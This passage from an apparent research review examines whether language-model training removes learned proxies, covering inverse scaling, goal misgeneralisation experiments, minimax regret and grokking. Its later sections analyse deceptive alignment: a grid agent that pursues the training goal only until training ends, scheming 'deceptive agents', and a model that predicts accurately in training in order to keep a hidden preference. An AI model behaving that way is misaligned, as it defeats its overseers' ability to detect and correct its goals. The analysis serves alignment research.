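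The power laws lead to the same conclusion for whole models. With one of their datasets, Held and colleagues report a loss on the science and mathematics questions of 2.45 at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.56 at 10²⁰. If the curve between them is a power law, the first tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 0.50 and the second by about 0.40. The second increase takes ten times as much computation as the first, so each operation lowers the loss by about a twelfth as much.

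Limited capacity is another obstacle that more training steps do not remove. In the comparison by Michaelov and colleagues, small models learned to follow longer sequences almost as well as large ones, but their predictions stayed closer to plain word frequencies. Held and colleagues separated the effects of model size and amount of text in their study of English varieties. Enlarging the model while holding the number of tokens fixed changed the gaps between varieties much as increasing both together did. Giving more text to a model with 40 million parameters improved its predictions for every variety but left the gaps as they were. Extra training on the same mixture can evidently lower the loss on every variety without making performance more even, at least in a network this small.

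The kind of text matters separately from its quantity. Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Scores on BLiMP rose most over the first 20 to 30 billion tokens and levelled off near 50 billion. Doubling the model's size raised the final score only from 78.6 to 79.0 percent. Repeating 42 billion tokens to fill the same budget, instead of using new text throughout, also made little difference (78.1 versus 78.9 percent).

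Changing the task did help. Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced about 64 billion of the tokens with exercises made from ordinary text, such as putting shuffled words back in order or correcting typos, and the scores rose to 80.2 and 80.8. The largest gain was on "islands", constructions that a question word cannot be moved out of, as in the ungrammatical "What did she meet the man who bought?". On these, the smaller model rose from 63.0 to 70.8 percent and the larger from 60.2 to 71.5. The networks were therefore large enough to improve, but ordinary text contained too few examples in which the distinction mattered, and the exercises supplied more. However, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both models scored about two points lower than those trained on ordinary text alone.

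### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. This need not contradict the claim that more training and larger models remove proxies, because the claim concerns prediction loss, while these tasks measure correct answers. A model can lose accuracy on a task because it has become better at predicting text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this kind of explanation, suggesting that the wrong answer may be more probable than the right one under the language-modelling objective. This has to be checked for each task.

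The best-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for such tasks. One of them tests whether a model recognises that modus tollens (if *p* then *q*; not *q*; therefore not *p*) is valid. In most of the model families in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), small models were right nearly every time and large ones almost never. The paper attributes this to the training text, which may contain many examples of the mistake because people often make it, and which larger models are better at imitating. If so, the large models are predicting the text accurately and the fault lies with the objective. This is an outer alignment problem, and further training on the same text would make it worse. The small models need not have reasoned well, since a model that always answered "valid" would get full marks.

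A second task, Memo Trap, asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase. A prompt might request a sentence ending in "bus" and then begin "The early bird catches the". Larger models have learned the proverb better and are more likely to write "worm". A learned shortcut is a more plausible explanation here, because in real text a writer who has just announced a changed ending usually supplies it, so a good predictor would favour "bus". A model that writes "worm" anyway has excess loss on such passages, but they are so rare that this adds almost nothing to its average loss. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that models still wrongly favour familiar word sequences as they grow and train on more data, and that this tendency may even increase.

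Hindsight neglect is harder to classify. The prompt describes several bets and says whether each was worth taking. In every example, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. The final bet's outcome doesn't match its expected value. For example, the bettor might win a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5. The expected value is −$89.50, so the correct answer is no, but larger models tended to answer yes. The examples fit a rule about expected value and a rule about outcomes equally well. The model infers the wrong rule from the prompt, so the error doesn't imply that training gave it a lasting preference for judging bets by their results. The error also isn't clearly a bad prediction, because the prompt leaves open which rule its writer was following.

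Other tasks in the collection contain an easy question that resembles the real one. For example, a model that overlooks the word "not" in a multiple-choice question will pick the answer to the opposite question. Training text includes exam papers with answer keys, which give the correct answer to the negated question. Overlooking "not" therefore raises the loss, so training should eventually correct this type of error.

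Many of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the Prize tasks, and on six of them accuracy fell with size and then recovered. With a single worked example in the prompt, accuracy on every task either recovered in this way or stayed level. We would expect the recovery with size if a mid-sized model had learned a shortcut that a larger one could improve on. But a worked example changes no parameters, so its effect suggests that the models it helped could already do the task and needed evidence about which task was intended.

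Newer systems have had further training after pre-training, and they can reason at length before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine Prize tasks with varying amounts of reasoning. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, although it fell on new tasks that the researchers had designed to make it fall. These tests varied the length of reasoning rather than model size, so they do not show what a larger pre-trained predictor would do without reasoning.

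Inverse scaling in model size has not disappeared either. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1 percent and large ones 41.5 percent. These problems made up between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark, and the comparison includes only problems on which large models do badly, so the 24.6-point gap is not typical. Restricting the length of answers reversed the ranking, which suggests that the larger models did worse partly because of how they wrote out their answers.

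*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that takes both images and text did worse than a smaller one on a group of questions. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger one recovered 43.5 percent of the questions it had lost. It still did worse in 96 cases and did better in 101. Shallow answering therefore explains part of the effect, but not the 96 remaining cases. These could reflect learned proxies, but larger models usually also see more training data, and the paper lists biases in that data among the possible causes.

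## Proxies that leave the training loss unchanged

Training can correct a model's reliance on word frequencies or familiar phrases because that reliance raises the loss. But a proxy that leads to the same outputs as prediction on every training text adds no excess loss. Any finite collection of text underdetermines the objective to some degree, because two objectives can lead to the same outputs on all of it and different outputs on new text. We therefore cannot infer from low loss that a model's objective is prediction, since whether it is depends on inductive bias.

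### Simplicity and ever more data

Hubinger and colleagues doubted in 2019 that training would favour the base objective for being simpler than its rivals. There are many more pseudo-aligned objectives than robustly aligned ones, so they expected some of the pseudo-aligned ones to be simpler. A commenter on the version they published as a series of posts objected that a single proxy rarely works in every situation. In a varied environment, a model would need many proxies and some way of trading them off, which could take more space to describe than the base objective. The commenter's example was human motivation, which includes wanting status and a faithful partner as well as food.

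Hubinger replied that the simplest objective that produces good behaviour in training will very rarely be the base objective. Training tests objectives only on finite data, and the base objective would have to be the simplest one that fits that data. How simple an objective is also depends on what its description can refer to. Avoiding pain, for example, is a simple objective only because a brain can refer to its own sensory signals.

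The commenter accepted that proxies are likely when data are limited, but distinguished training that prefers simple algorithms from training that prefers fast ones. If training always selected the simplest algorithm that fits the data, and the data grew to cover everything that matters, it should eventually arrive at the base objective. Training that always selected the fastest algorithm would probably produce a lookup table, which gives arbitrary answers to anything outside the data. Hubinger broadly agreed that penalising description length works against pseudo-alignment and that penalising computation encourages it, though with exceptions.

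A rough calculation shows how far this argument can go. Take the earlier case of a 20-bit objective with just over a million shorter rivals, and suppose one distinguishing example is enough to rule out a rival. A rival that disagrees with the base objective on a fraction α of examples survives *N* independent examples with probability (1 − α)^*N*. The probability that any rival with at least this rate of disagreement survives is therefore at most

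$$2^{20}(1-\alpha)^N \approx e^{\,20\ln 2 \,-\, \alpha N}$$

If α is one in a million, 18.5 million examples bring this below 1 percent. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so a learner of this kind would soon eliminate rivals that disagree only rarely. But a rival that never disagrees on the training distribution has an α of zero and survives any amount of data from it, so the commenter's argument requires data from every situation that matters. Gradient descent also doesn't reject an objective for one bad prediction.

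### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known experiment on a proxy that leaves the training loss unchanged uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to increase the reward its actions earn. The network was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the training levels, so moving right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

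Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, an agent trained with the coin on the right got it in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava.

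A few distinguishing levels made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in new levels, and higher percentages helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41 percent of random levels, as the 2023 figures suggest, then it loses at most 0.8 percent of the possible reward when 2 percent of levels are random. That small difference was enough for training to change the agent's behaviour. The distinguishing levels do not have to cover every new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

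A proxy can also survive after it has begun to hurt performance. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which in training always lay in the top right corner. When they enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, going to the corner no longer always worked, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Even a clear failure may not show which proxy the network has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

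In a different maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Training had not favoured colour over shape, so its preference for colour came from inductive bias.

The experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that an entirely correct training signal can be consistent with more than one learned behaviour, and that a few distinguishing examples can determine which one the network learns. They say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers. A network with a habit of moving right and no internal search would behave the same way.

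### One token in a million

Two levels in a hundred is a high rate by the standards of pre-training. Suppose that a proxy optimiser and a good predictor differ on one token in a million, and that the proxy optimiser's loss on that token is higher by 2 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The difference in average loss is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 2 = 0.000002 \text{ nats per token}$$

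Nobody comparing two models' average losses would notice this. But a user might give the model a text made up entirely of such tokens, and the proxy optimiser's loss would then be 2 nats higher than a good predictor's on every token. It would typically give the actual token about a seventh of the probability that the good predictor gives it.

The training text contains evidence against the proxy. Ten trillion tokens would include ten million of these cases, and a batch of four million tokens would include about four. Each case pushes the parameters towards reducing the error. These small pushes can add up if the correction uses parameters that little other text depends on, but if it uses parameters that also matter for common text, updates from the other 999,999 tokens in each million can easily undo it.

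In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for agents that earn rewards. They divide situations, or levels, into two groups. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than *C*. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training and a larger fraction β of deployment, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Real training stops short of the optimum, so they assume it finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible.

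If α is no greater than ε, at least one policy that training might find is perfect for the proxy but falls short on the true goal by more than β*C* in deployment. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no reward in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is 0.001, β is 1 and *C* is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

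The theorem shows that training on an average permits such a policy, but not that training will produce it, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive bias out of the model. Prediction loss has no upper limit, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The token example has the same form, though, since stopping within 0.000002 nats of the best achievable loss does not rule out the proxy.

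### Training on the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train against the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best reward any policy could get there and the reward that π gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *V* is the expected reward for the true goal. A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels with the highest regret, and training adjusts the policy to lower that regret. The aim is to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, so the method is called minimax regret.

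The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε in every level. Its average regret is therefore at most ε for any mixture of levels in deployment, whatever the value of α. A policy that has a regret of 0.5 in one level out of a thousand and zero in the rest has an average regret of only 0.0005, but its maximum regret is 0.5, so training that reaches an ε below 0.5 would rule it out.

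The regret-based methods did somewhat less well in practice than in theory. When the cheese usually lay in the top left corner of a maze, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked with 1 percent. The most powerful one worked in every game at every proportion above zero that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to one maze in 100,000. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward for each maze exactly. When regret was estimated from the agent's own results instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a harder game about keys and chests, because the agent seldom got a high reward by luck and the estimates were biased. When no training maze had the cheese outside the corner, the method succeeded only if the adversary could create such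 mazes by moving the cheese.

For a language model, the counterpart of regret is excess loss. An adversary that found the texts with the highest excess loss would find the one token in a million where the proxy fails. But excess loss is very hard to measure, and selecting texts by their total loss would favour random strings of characters, which no model can predict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a similar failure when their adversary chose mazes with the lowest reward instead of the highest regret. For most training mixtures, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the mazes the adversary collected, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

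Knowing the excess loss exactly would only partly solve the problem, because the adversary would also select prompts that are too hard for any model of limited size, such as requests for the prime factors of huge numbers. A real language model therefore cannot get its regret close to zero on every text, and its worst failures may have nothing to do with a proxy.

### When longer training changed the rule

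Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested whether more training could make up for having few distinguishing levels. They used a game in which the cheese usually lies on a dish, and extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When the cheese and the dish were in different places in one maze in a thousand, the mouse gradually stopped going for the dish. At lower proportions the extra steps brought diminishing returns, and 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

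The input format also mattered. The map of the maze marked the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked each in a single layer, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy at low proportions. The extra layers added no information about the maze and did not change the reward, but they made the dish easier to learn.

Longer training can change what a network has learned even after its training accuracy is perfect. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. Some networks fitted the training examples while doing no better than chance on unseen ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the unseen examples after much more training. This took longer with smaller datasets.

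Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the overall size of the network's parameters. As that size increases, the training loss falls and then stays low, like an L, while the loss on new examples falls and then rises, like a U. A network with large parameters can therefore fit the training data perfectly, on the flat part of the L, while still far from the bottom of the U. The training loss does little to move it from there, but a penalty on large parameters can slowly bring it to the bottom of the U. Using this explanation, they produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the original kind of task. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found the delay in linear regression and other simpler methods, and suggest that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for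 a solution.

Grokking supports the commenter's view that a preference for simplicity can replace a learned rule when the loss alone does not, but it has limited relevance to pre-training. Grokking usually replaces memorisation of a small dataset that the network is trained on repeatedly. A language model is trained mostly on new text, where relying on memorised answers would immediately raise the loss. A proxy such as grammaticality also holds on new training text, so it could last much longer.

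### From the nearest noun to the subject

Experiments with grammar come closer to an example of a lasting proxy. A network trained to put "The dogs near the gates barked" into the present tense could make the verb agree with the subject, "dogs", or with the nearest noun, "gates". Either rule gives "bark". Only a sentence such as "The dogs near the gate barked" distinguishes them, because the subject rule still gives "bark" but the nearest-noun rule gives "barks". Researchers call the nearest-noun rule linear, because it uses word order, and the subject rule hierarchical, because it uses sentence structure.

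Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small transformers on this task and on turning statements into questions. For questions, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. In both tasks, every training example fitted both rules. Earlier studies had stopped training once accuracy on such examples levelled off, and concluded that transformers learn the linear rule. Murty and colleagues continued to 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers rose from below 40 percent to a little under 90 percent for questions, and from below 50 percent to a little under 80 percent for tenses.

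This happened only in some networks. Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers, using ten random starting points for each depth. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually got at least 80 percent of the distinguishing sentences right, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. The best predictor of which depths would succeed was how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree, with words combining into phrases and phrases into sentences. The size of the parameters and the concentration of the networks' attention did not predict which depths would succeed.

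The prediction loss may still have been falling while the rule changed. A model that gives the right word a probability of 99 percent already has perfect accuracy, but raising that probability to 99.9 percent cuts its loss from 0.0145 to 0.0014 bits. So the results do not show that the rule changed independently of the loss.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the change to particular sentences in the training data. Besides the question task, the networks had a second task of copying statements. Some of these statements were centre-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main one, as in "The dogs that chased the cat do bark". Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starting points on each version of the data. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements were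 centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule. Every network in both groups had perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

The copied statements contained no examples of forming a question, so they could not directly contradict the linear rule. But they made it useful to keep track of sentence structure, and the networks then relied on that structure when forming questions. This is encouraging for language models, because pre-training mixes a huge number of tasks, and one task may favour the intended rule where another does not distinguish it from a proxy.

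The results with mixed data were less reassuring. When about 10 percent of the copied statements were of the simpler kind that favours the linear rule, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and scored 100 percent on the distinguishing sentences, while others settled on the linear rule and scored zero. Others switched between the two rules throughout training, although their accuracy on ordinary examples remained stable. The outcome depended only on the random starting point.

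Greater variety helped the networks settle on a general rule, but the balance of the data determined whether it was the better one. With fewer than five sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements, networks memorised the structures they had seen. The networks were unstable with between five and 20 structures, and reliably adopted the hierarchical rule with 50 or more. But when only 1 percent of the copied statements were centre-embedded, greater variety among them led the networks to settle more firmly on the linear rule.

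Qin and colleagues conclude that the slow transition Murty and colleagues found comes from competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. When all the data favour one rule, networks learn it without a gradual transition, so longer training has no further effect. These results come from artificial English with a 72-word vocabulary, and Qin and colleagues caution that they may not hold for larger models.

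### Sentence structure in place of meaning

Larger models can acquire a similar shortcut when their training data let them use it without raising the training loss. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which means they trained them further on a small dataset. Its 21,606 examples were facts from different domains, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each domain had its own template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately neutral, indicating only that the two things in each fact, such as a place and a country, were associated.

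Shaib and colleagues then changed the wording and tested each version with the domain's own template and templates from other domains. The table shows the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model that was already instruction-tuned.

| Wording | Template from the same domain | Template from another domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
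| Random words of the right parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy if the template stayed the same. In Shaib and colleagues' illustration, a model that answers "France" when someone asks where Paris is located also answers "France" when someone asks where Paris is "undefined". Using another domain's template more than halved accuracy, even though the wording still expressed an association between the same two things. Larger models didn't avoid this drop. With the training wording, it was 0.51 for the smallest model, 0.41 for the middle one and 0.54 for the largest. However, accuracy was low with random words, so the sequence of parts of speech was not enough by itself to produce the answer.

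Shaib and colleagues built the link between template and domain into the data, so these numbers show that models can learn the link but give little evidence of how often they learn it from ordinary text. Tests of models without this training gave mixed results. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.61 to 0.46 for OLMo-2-7B when the template came from another domain, but only from 0.84 to 0.81 for Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model.

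It is also debatable whether the fine-tuned models were predicting badly. In their fine-tuning data, the template for genres was always followed by a genre. Suppose a model is now given this template with "Paris" as the subject. The template suggests a genre but the subject suggests a country, and the data never showed which should take priority. A predictor that relied on the template and one that relied on the subject would have had the same fine-tuning loss. The fine-tuning data therefore give no reason to call the first predictor wrong, although its answer would be wrong for someone who wants to know where Paris is.

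### What the predictor's camera shows

The same ambiguity affects the prediction objective itself. "The actual next token" is well defined on the training text because that text already exists, but a prompt a user has just typed has no actual next token until somebody writes one. A model therefore needs some notion of where the text would come from. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call this notion the model's "camera", meaning whatever turns the state of the world into the tokens the model observes.

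Suppose a model trained on news websites from 2015 to 2022 is given an article dated 12 March 2040. If its camera is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", the article must be fiction, a forecast or a misprint, and the model should continue it as such. If its camera is "whatever these websites publish, at any date", the model should try to predict the real news of 2040. A general inductor would also consider stranger sources, perhaps including a computer simulation of the websites. All of these cameras fit the training text perfectly but lead to different predictions for the same prompt. No number of additional articles from 2015 to 2022 would distinguish between the first two.

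An agent that minimises its cross-entropy loss faces a further problem outside training, where there is no loss to minimise. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest that it would have to work out what the training set would contain if it were still in training. A model also has to handle cases where the data could come from several sources, or where no humans are left to collect any.

This complicates the claim by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues that prediction is a simple objective. They argue that a network which already models the world needs almost no extra description to aim for low cross-entropy loss. But they acknowledge that the network also has to specify a camera, in enough detail to single out one way of extending the data collection beyond the training set. In the earlier calculation, each extra bit doubles the number of shorter rivals, so a camera that took ten bits to describe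 would multiply them by about a thousand. They suggest collecting the data as straightforwardly as possible, so that the intended camera is easy to specify. That could make training more likely to find this camera, but it would not raise the loss of any other camera that fits the data.

The network might not store the objective directly. In what Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call internal alignment, the parameters contain the prediction goal. In corrigible alignment, they contain only a pointer to it, and the model uses its knowledge of the world to work out what the goal involves. The pointer can also lead to something that matches the goal in training but differs from it elsewhere, which AI safety researchers call corrigible pseudo-alignment. The model then pursues its best but mistaken account of the training objective.

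Suppose a developer removes badly written pages before training. One model's pointer leads to "the next token of this text", and another's leads to "the next token, given that this text passed the developer's filter". The two models have the same training loss because every training text passed the filter. Given a hurried text message, the second model would expect better spelling and grammar than the message contains, much like a model with a grammatical proxy. Adding unfiltered messages to the training text would correct this. But the second model had been pursuing a proxy, rather than the prediction objective itself, only if the training objective included predicting text that the filter would have removed, and that can't be determined from the original training text.

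## What could replace the proxy: prediction as a goal or as a means

If a proxy no longer makes a model less accurate, the model may have made prediction its goal, or it may predict well because that serves some other goal. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider nine candidates and reject four, including the proxy-aligned agent. Prediction plays a different role in each of the remaining five.

### The five remaining structures

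In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger uses an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a huge business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates, the saints, sincerely want to help. Sycophants want to keep the child happy and satisfy the letter of their instructions, and schemers want the business for their own purposes. All of them would try to impress the child in an interview.

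Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe each structure by what it tracks (its "camera") and by how it turns its expectations into an output.

| Structure | What it tracks | How it chooses its output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent minimising its loss | The text that the training set would contain | Picks the probabilities with the lowest expected loss |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | Prompts over a long period, with their correct continuations | Picks the policy with the best total score, even if some predictions suffer |
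| Deceptive agent | The quantity it wants, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Picks whatever raises that quantity most |
| General inductor | Every process that could be producing its data | Averages over these processes, weighted by their probability |
| Predictive model of the world | One physical process of data collection | Outputs what that process would record next |

They regard the agents that minimise loss or maximise long-run accuracy as variants of the sycophant. The deceptive agent is the schemer.

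All five can have low loss on the training text, so any of them could close the loss gap. Only the loss-minimising agent literally closes the objective gap, because its internal objective is the base objective. A deceptive agent leaves the objective gap open however well it predicts, and so does the long-run agent, which would accept a worse prediction now for better ones later. The general inductor and the predictive model output their best estimates of the probabilities, but they may do this without searching for outputs that score well. In that case, training has removed the proxy without replacing it with another internal objective. In the paper version, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues note that the 2019 definitions of inner and outer alignment don't really apply to predictive models, because their subject is no longer learned optimisers.

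### Agents that care about their loss

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues want a purely predictive model, which they define as myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can without regard for later ones. Such a model would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They don't want an agent that minimises its cross-entropy loss on all data, even though it would be robustly aligned by the 2019 definitions. An agent that valued low loss and planned ahead would have a reason to turn the world into a supercomputer. Even an agent that cared only about the current token might tamper with the stored loss if it found a way, as in Wei Dai's example.

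Cohen and Hutter examine an argument that they trace to a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to this argument, good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, so a predictor might contain a component that makes these choices with accuracy as its goal. Control over humanity's resources would help with most goals, so the component would seek it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the component has never seen its choices affect anything outside the current computation. It could explain its experience by assuming that its choices affect only that computation, or that they affect a physical computer on Earth. The second explanation needs extra rules connecting each possible choice to the state of the machine. Knowing a lot about Earth doesn't supply these rules, because planning also involves choices that the component never makes. An agent that prefers simple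 explanations should therefore adopt the first. This is a good reason to doubt that the component would discover the outside world by experience, but it is less convincing if the component can draw on detailed descriptions of computers running language models, since the extra rules might then be simple to specify.

The agent that maximises long-run accuracy would be harder to recognise. Suppose a model predicts a word, a computer draws the word from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then predicts what follows. Human writers choose each of two words half the time. The model's expected loss on what follows is 3 bits after the first word and 1 bit after the second. If the model gives each word its true probability of 50 percent, its expected loss is 1 bit on the word, measured against human choices, and 2 bits on what follows. If it gives the second word 75 percent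 instead, the loss on the word rises to 1.21 bits but the loss on what follows falls to 1.50, so the total falls from 3.00 to 2.71.

In pre-training, the text is already written, so the model's output can't change it. The same distortion would raise the total to 3.21 bits. An agent that understood the difference would predict honestly throughout pre-training and distort its predictions only when people used them to generate text.

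The general inductor has no such incentive, but it may draw strange conclusions about where its data come from. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which the inductor infers that intelligent beings may be broadcasting its data. These beings copy random worlds in the hope that some predictor will take their broadcasts seriously, then insert well-timed errors to influence the predictor's world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the inductor can explain the same data with a shorter hypothesis, in which the data come directly from one of those worlds. Both hypotheses must specify the world and where in it the data arise, so including the broadcasters only adds complexity. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are less confident, and would prefer a model that rules out simulated sources from the start.

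### Two routes to deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Only the first two rounds are training. If the agent goes to B in the first round, an update changes its goal to A, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

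This strategy makes sense only if the agent's goal extends beyond the next parameter update, the agent knows roughly what objective training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger's talk covers two accounts of the inductive bias that could lead to such an agent. If training has high path dependence, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, depending on what each learned along the way. If it has low path dependence, they all produce essentially the same model, the simplest one that fits the data. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible.

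The evidence on path dependence is mixed. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised alike and sometimes very differently, which suggests high path dependence. As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking and research by Mingard and others, which found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling of parameters does, counting only samples that fit the data. Grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues suggest that the data also affect how path-dependent training is, since the random starting point decided the outcome only when the data were mixed.

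In the high path-dependence route, a model's understanding of the training objective improves faster than its proxy does. If the proxy is collecting gold coins in the current round of a game, gradient descent could replace that goal or extend it to coins in all future rounds. Extending it would give the model a reason to score well now. Hubinger considers the extension the easier change.

The low path-dependence route does not require an earlier proxy. If training favours the simplest model that predicts well, it may favour one with a very simple long-term goal, provided the model can work out that good predictions serve this goal.

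Both routes require the true goal to be complex. If it is simple, a few corrections may turn the proxy into the true goal before the model's understanding advances much further. A simplicity bias strongly favours a long-term goal over the true goal only if the true goal takes many more bits to describe.

### How many bits prediction takes

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues reply that the goal of prediction takes very little extra description once a predictor has a good model of the world, which honest and deceptive predictors both need. The goal "satisfy human preferences" takes far longer to describe, because a description of it would have to include how preferences follow from facts about the world.

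To see how much this matters, suppose that training favours each model in proportion to 2 to the power of minus its description length. Let *g* be the number of bits that describe the goal and *k* the number that describe what the model tracks, with subscript *d* for the deceptive model and *p* for the honest predictor. Then

$$\frac{\text{weight of the deceptive model}}{\text{weight of the honest predictor}} = 2^{\,(g_p + k_p) - (g_d + k_d)}$$

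Suppose a paperclip goal takes 30 bits in all. If the intended goal is to satisfy human preferences, which takes 100 bits, the deceptive model is favoured by a factor of 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. If the intended goal is prediction, which also takes 30 bits, neither model is favoured. But if specifying a camera that excludes simulated sources adds ten bits to the prediction goal, the deceptive model is favoured again, by a factor of about a thousand. It loses this advantage if specifying what counts as a paperclip takes another ten bits. The simplicity of prediction therefore makes deception much less likely than it would be for a complex goal, but which model training prefers remains unsettled because nobody can measure the real lengths.

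The formula also compares only one goal with another. If a thousand long-term goals of similar length would all lead to good predictions in training, their combined weight is about a thousand times that of a single one.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues share some of these doubts. They worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" could be the most compact description of a camera that looks right in training. A deceptive model could work out at run time which predictions training rewards, so it would not have to store the correct camera. This would shorten its description but require extra computation on every token, so a training method that also favoured fast solutions would make such a model less likely.

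### A preference for "banana"

Johannes Treutlein, a co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, gives an example in which the model's time horizon determines whether training corrects a proxy. A language model has a preference for outputting the word "banana". The preference might have arisen during training on texts about fruit, where it often helped.

Suppose the model now moves 5 percent of its probability to "banana" at every position in texts about other things, where the word almost never comes next. Its excess loss is

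$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.074 \text{ bits per token}$$

This is tens of thousands of times the loss from the proxy that failed on one token in a million. A myopic model would act on the preference at every opportunity, so training would constantly produce evidence against it.

A model that planned ahead could reason that saying "banana" now would lead training to remove its preference for the word. It would therefore predict accurately during training to get more chances to say it later. Its excess loss would be zero, so training would have nothing to correct. Treutlein suggests the model might even try to use the updates to strengthen its preference.

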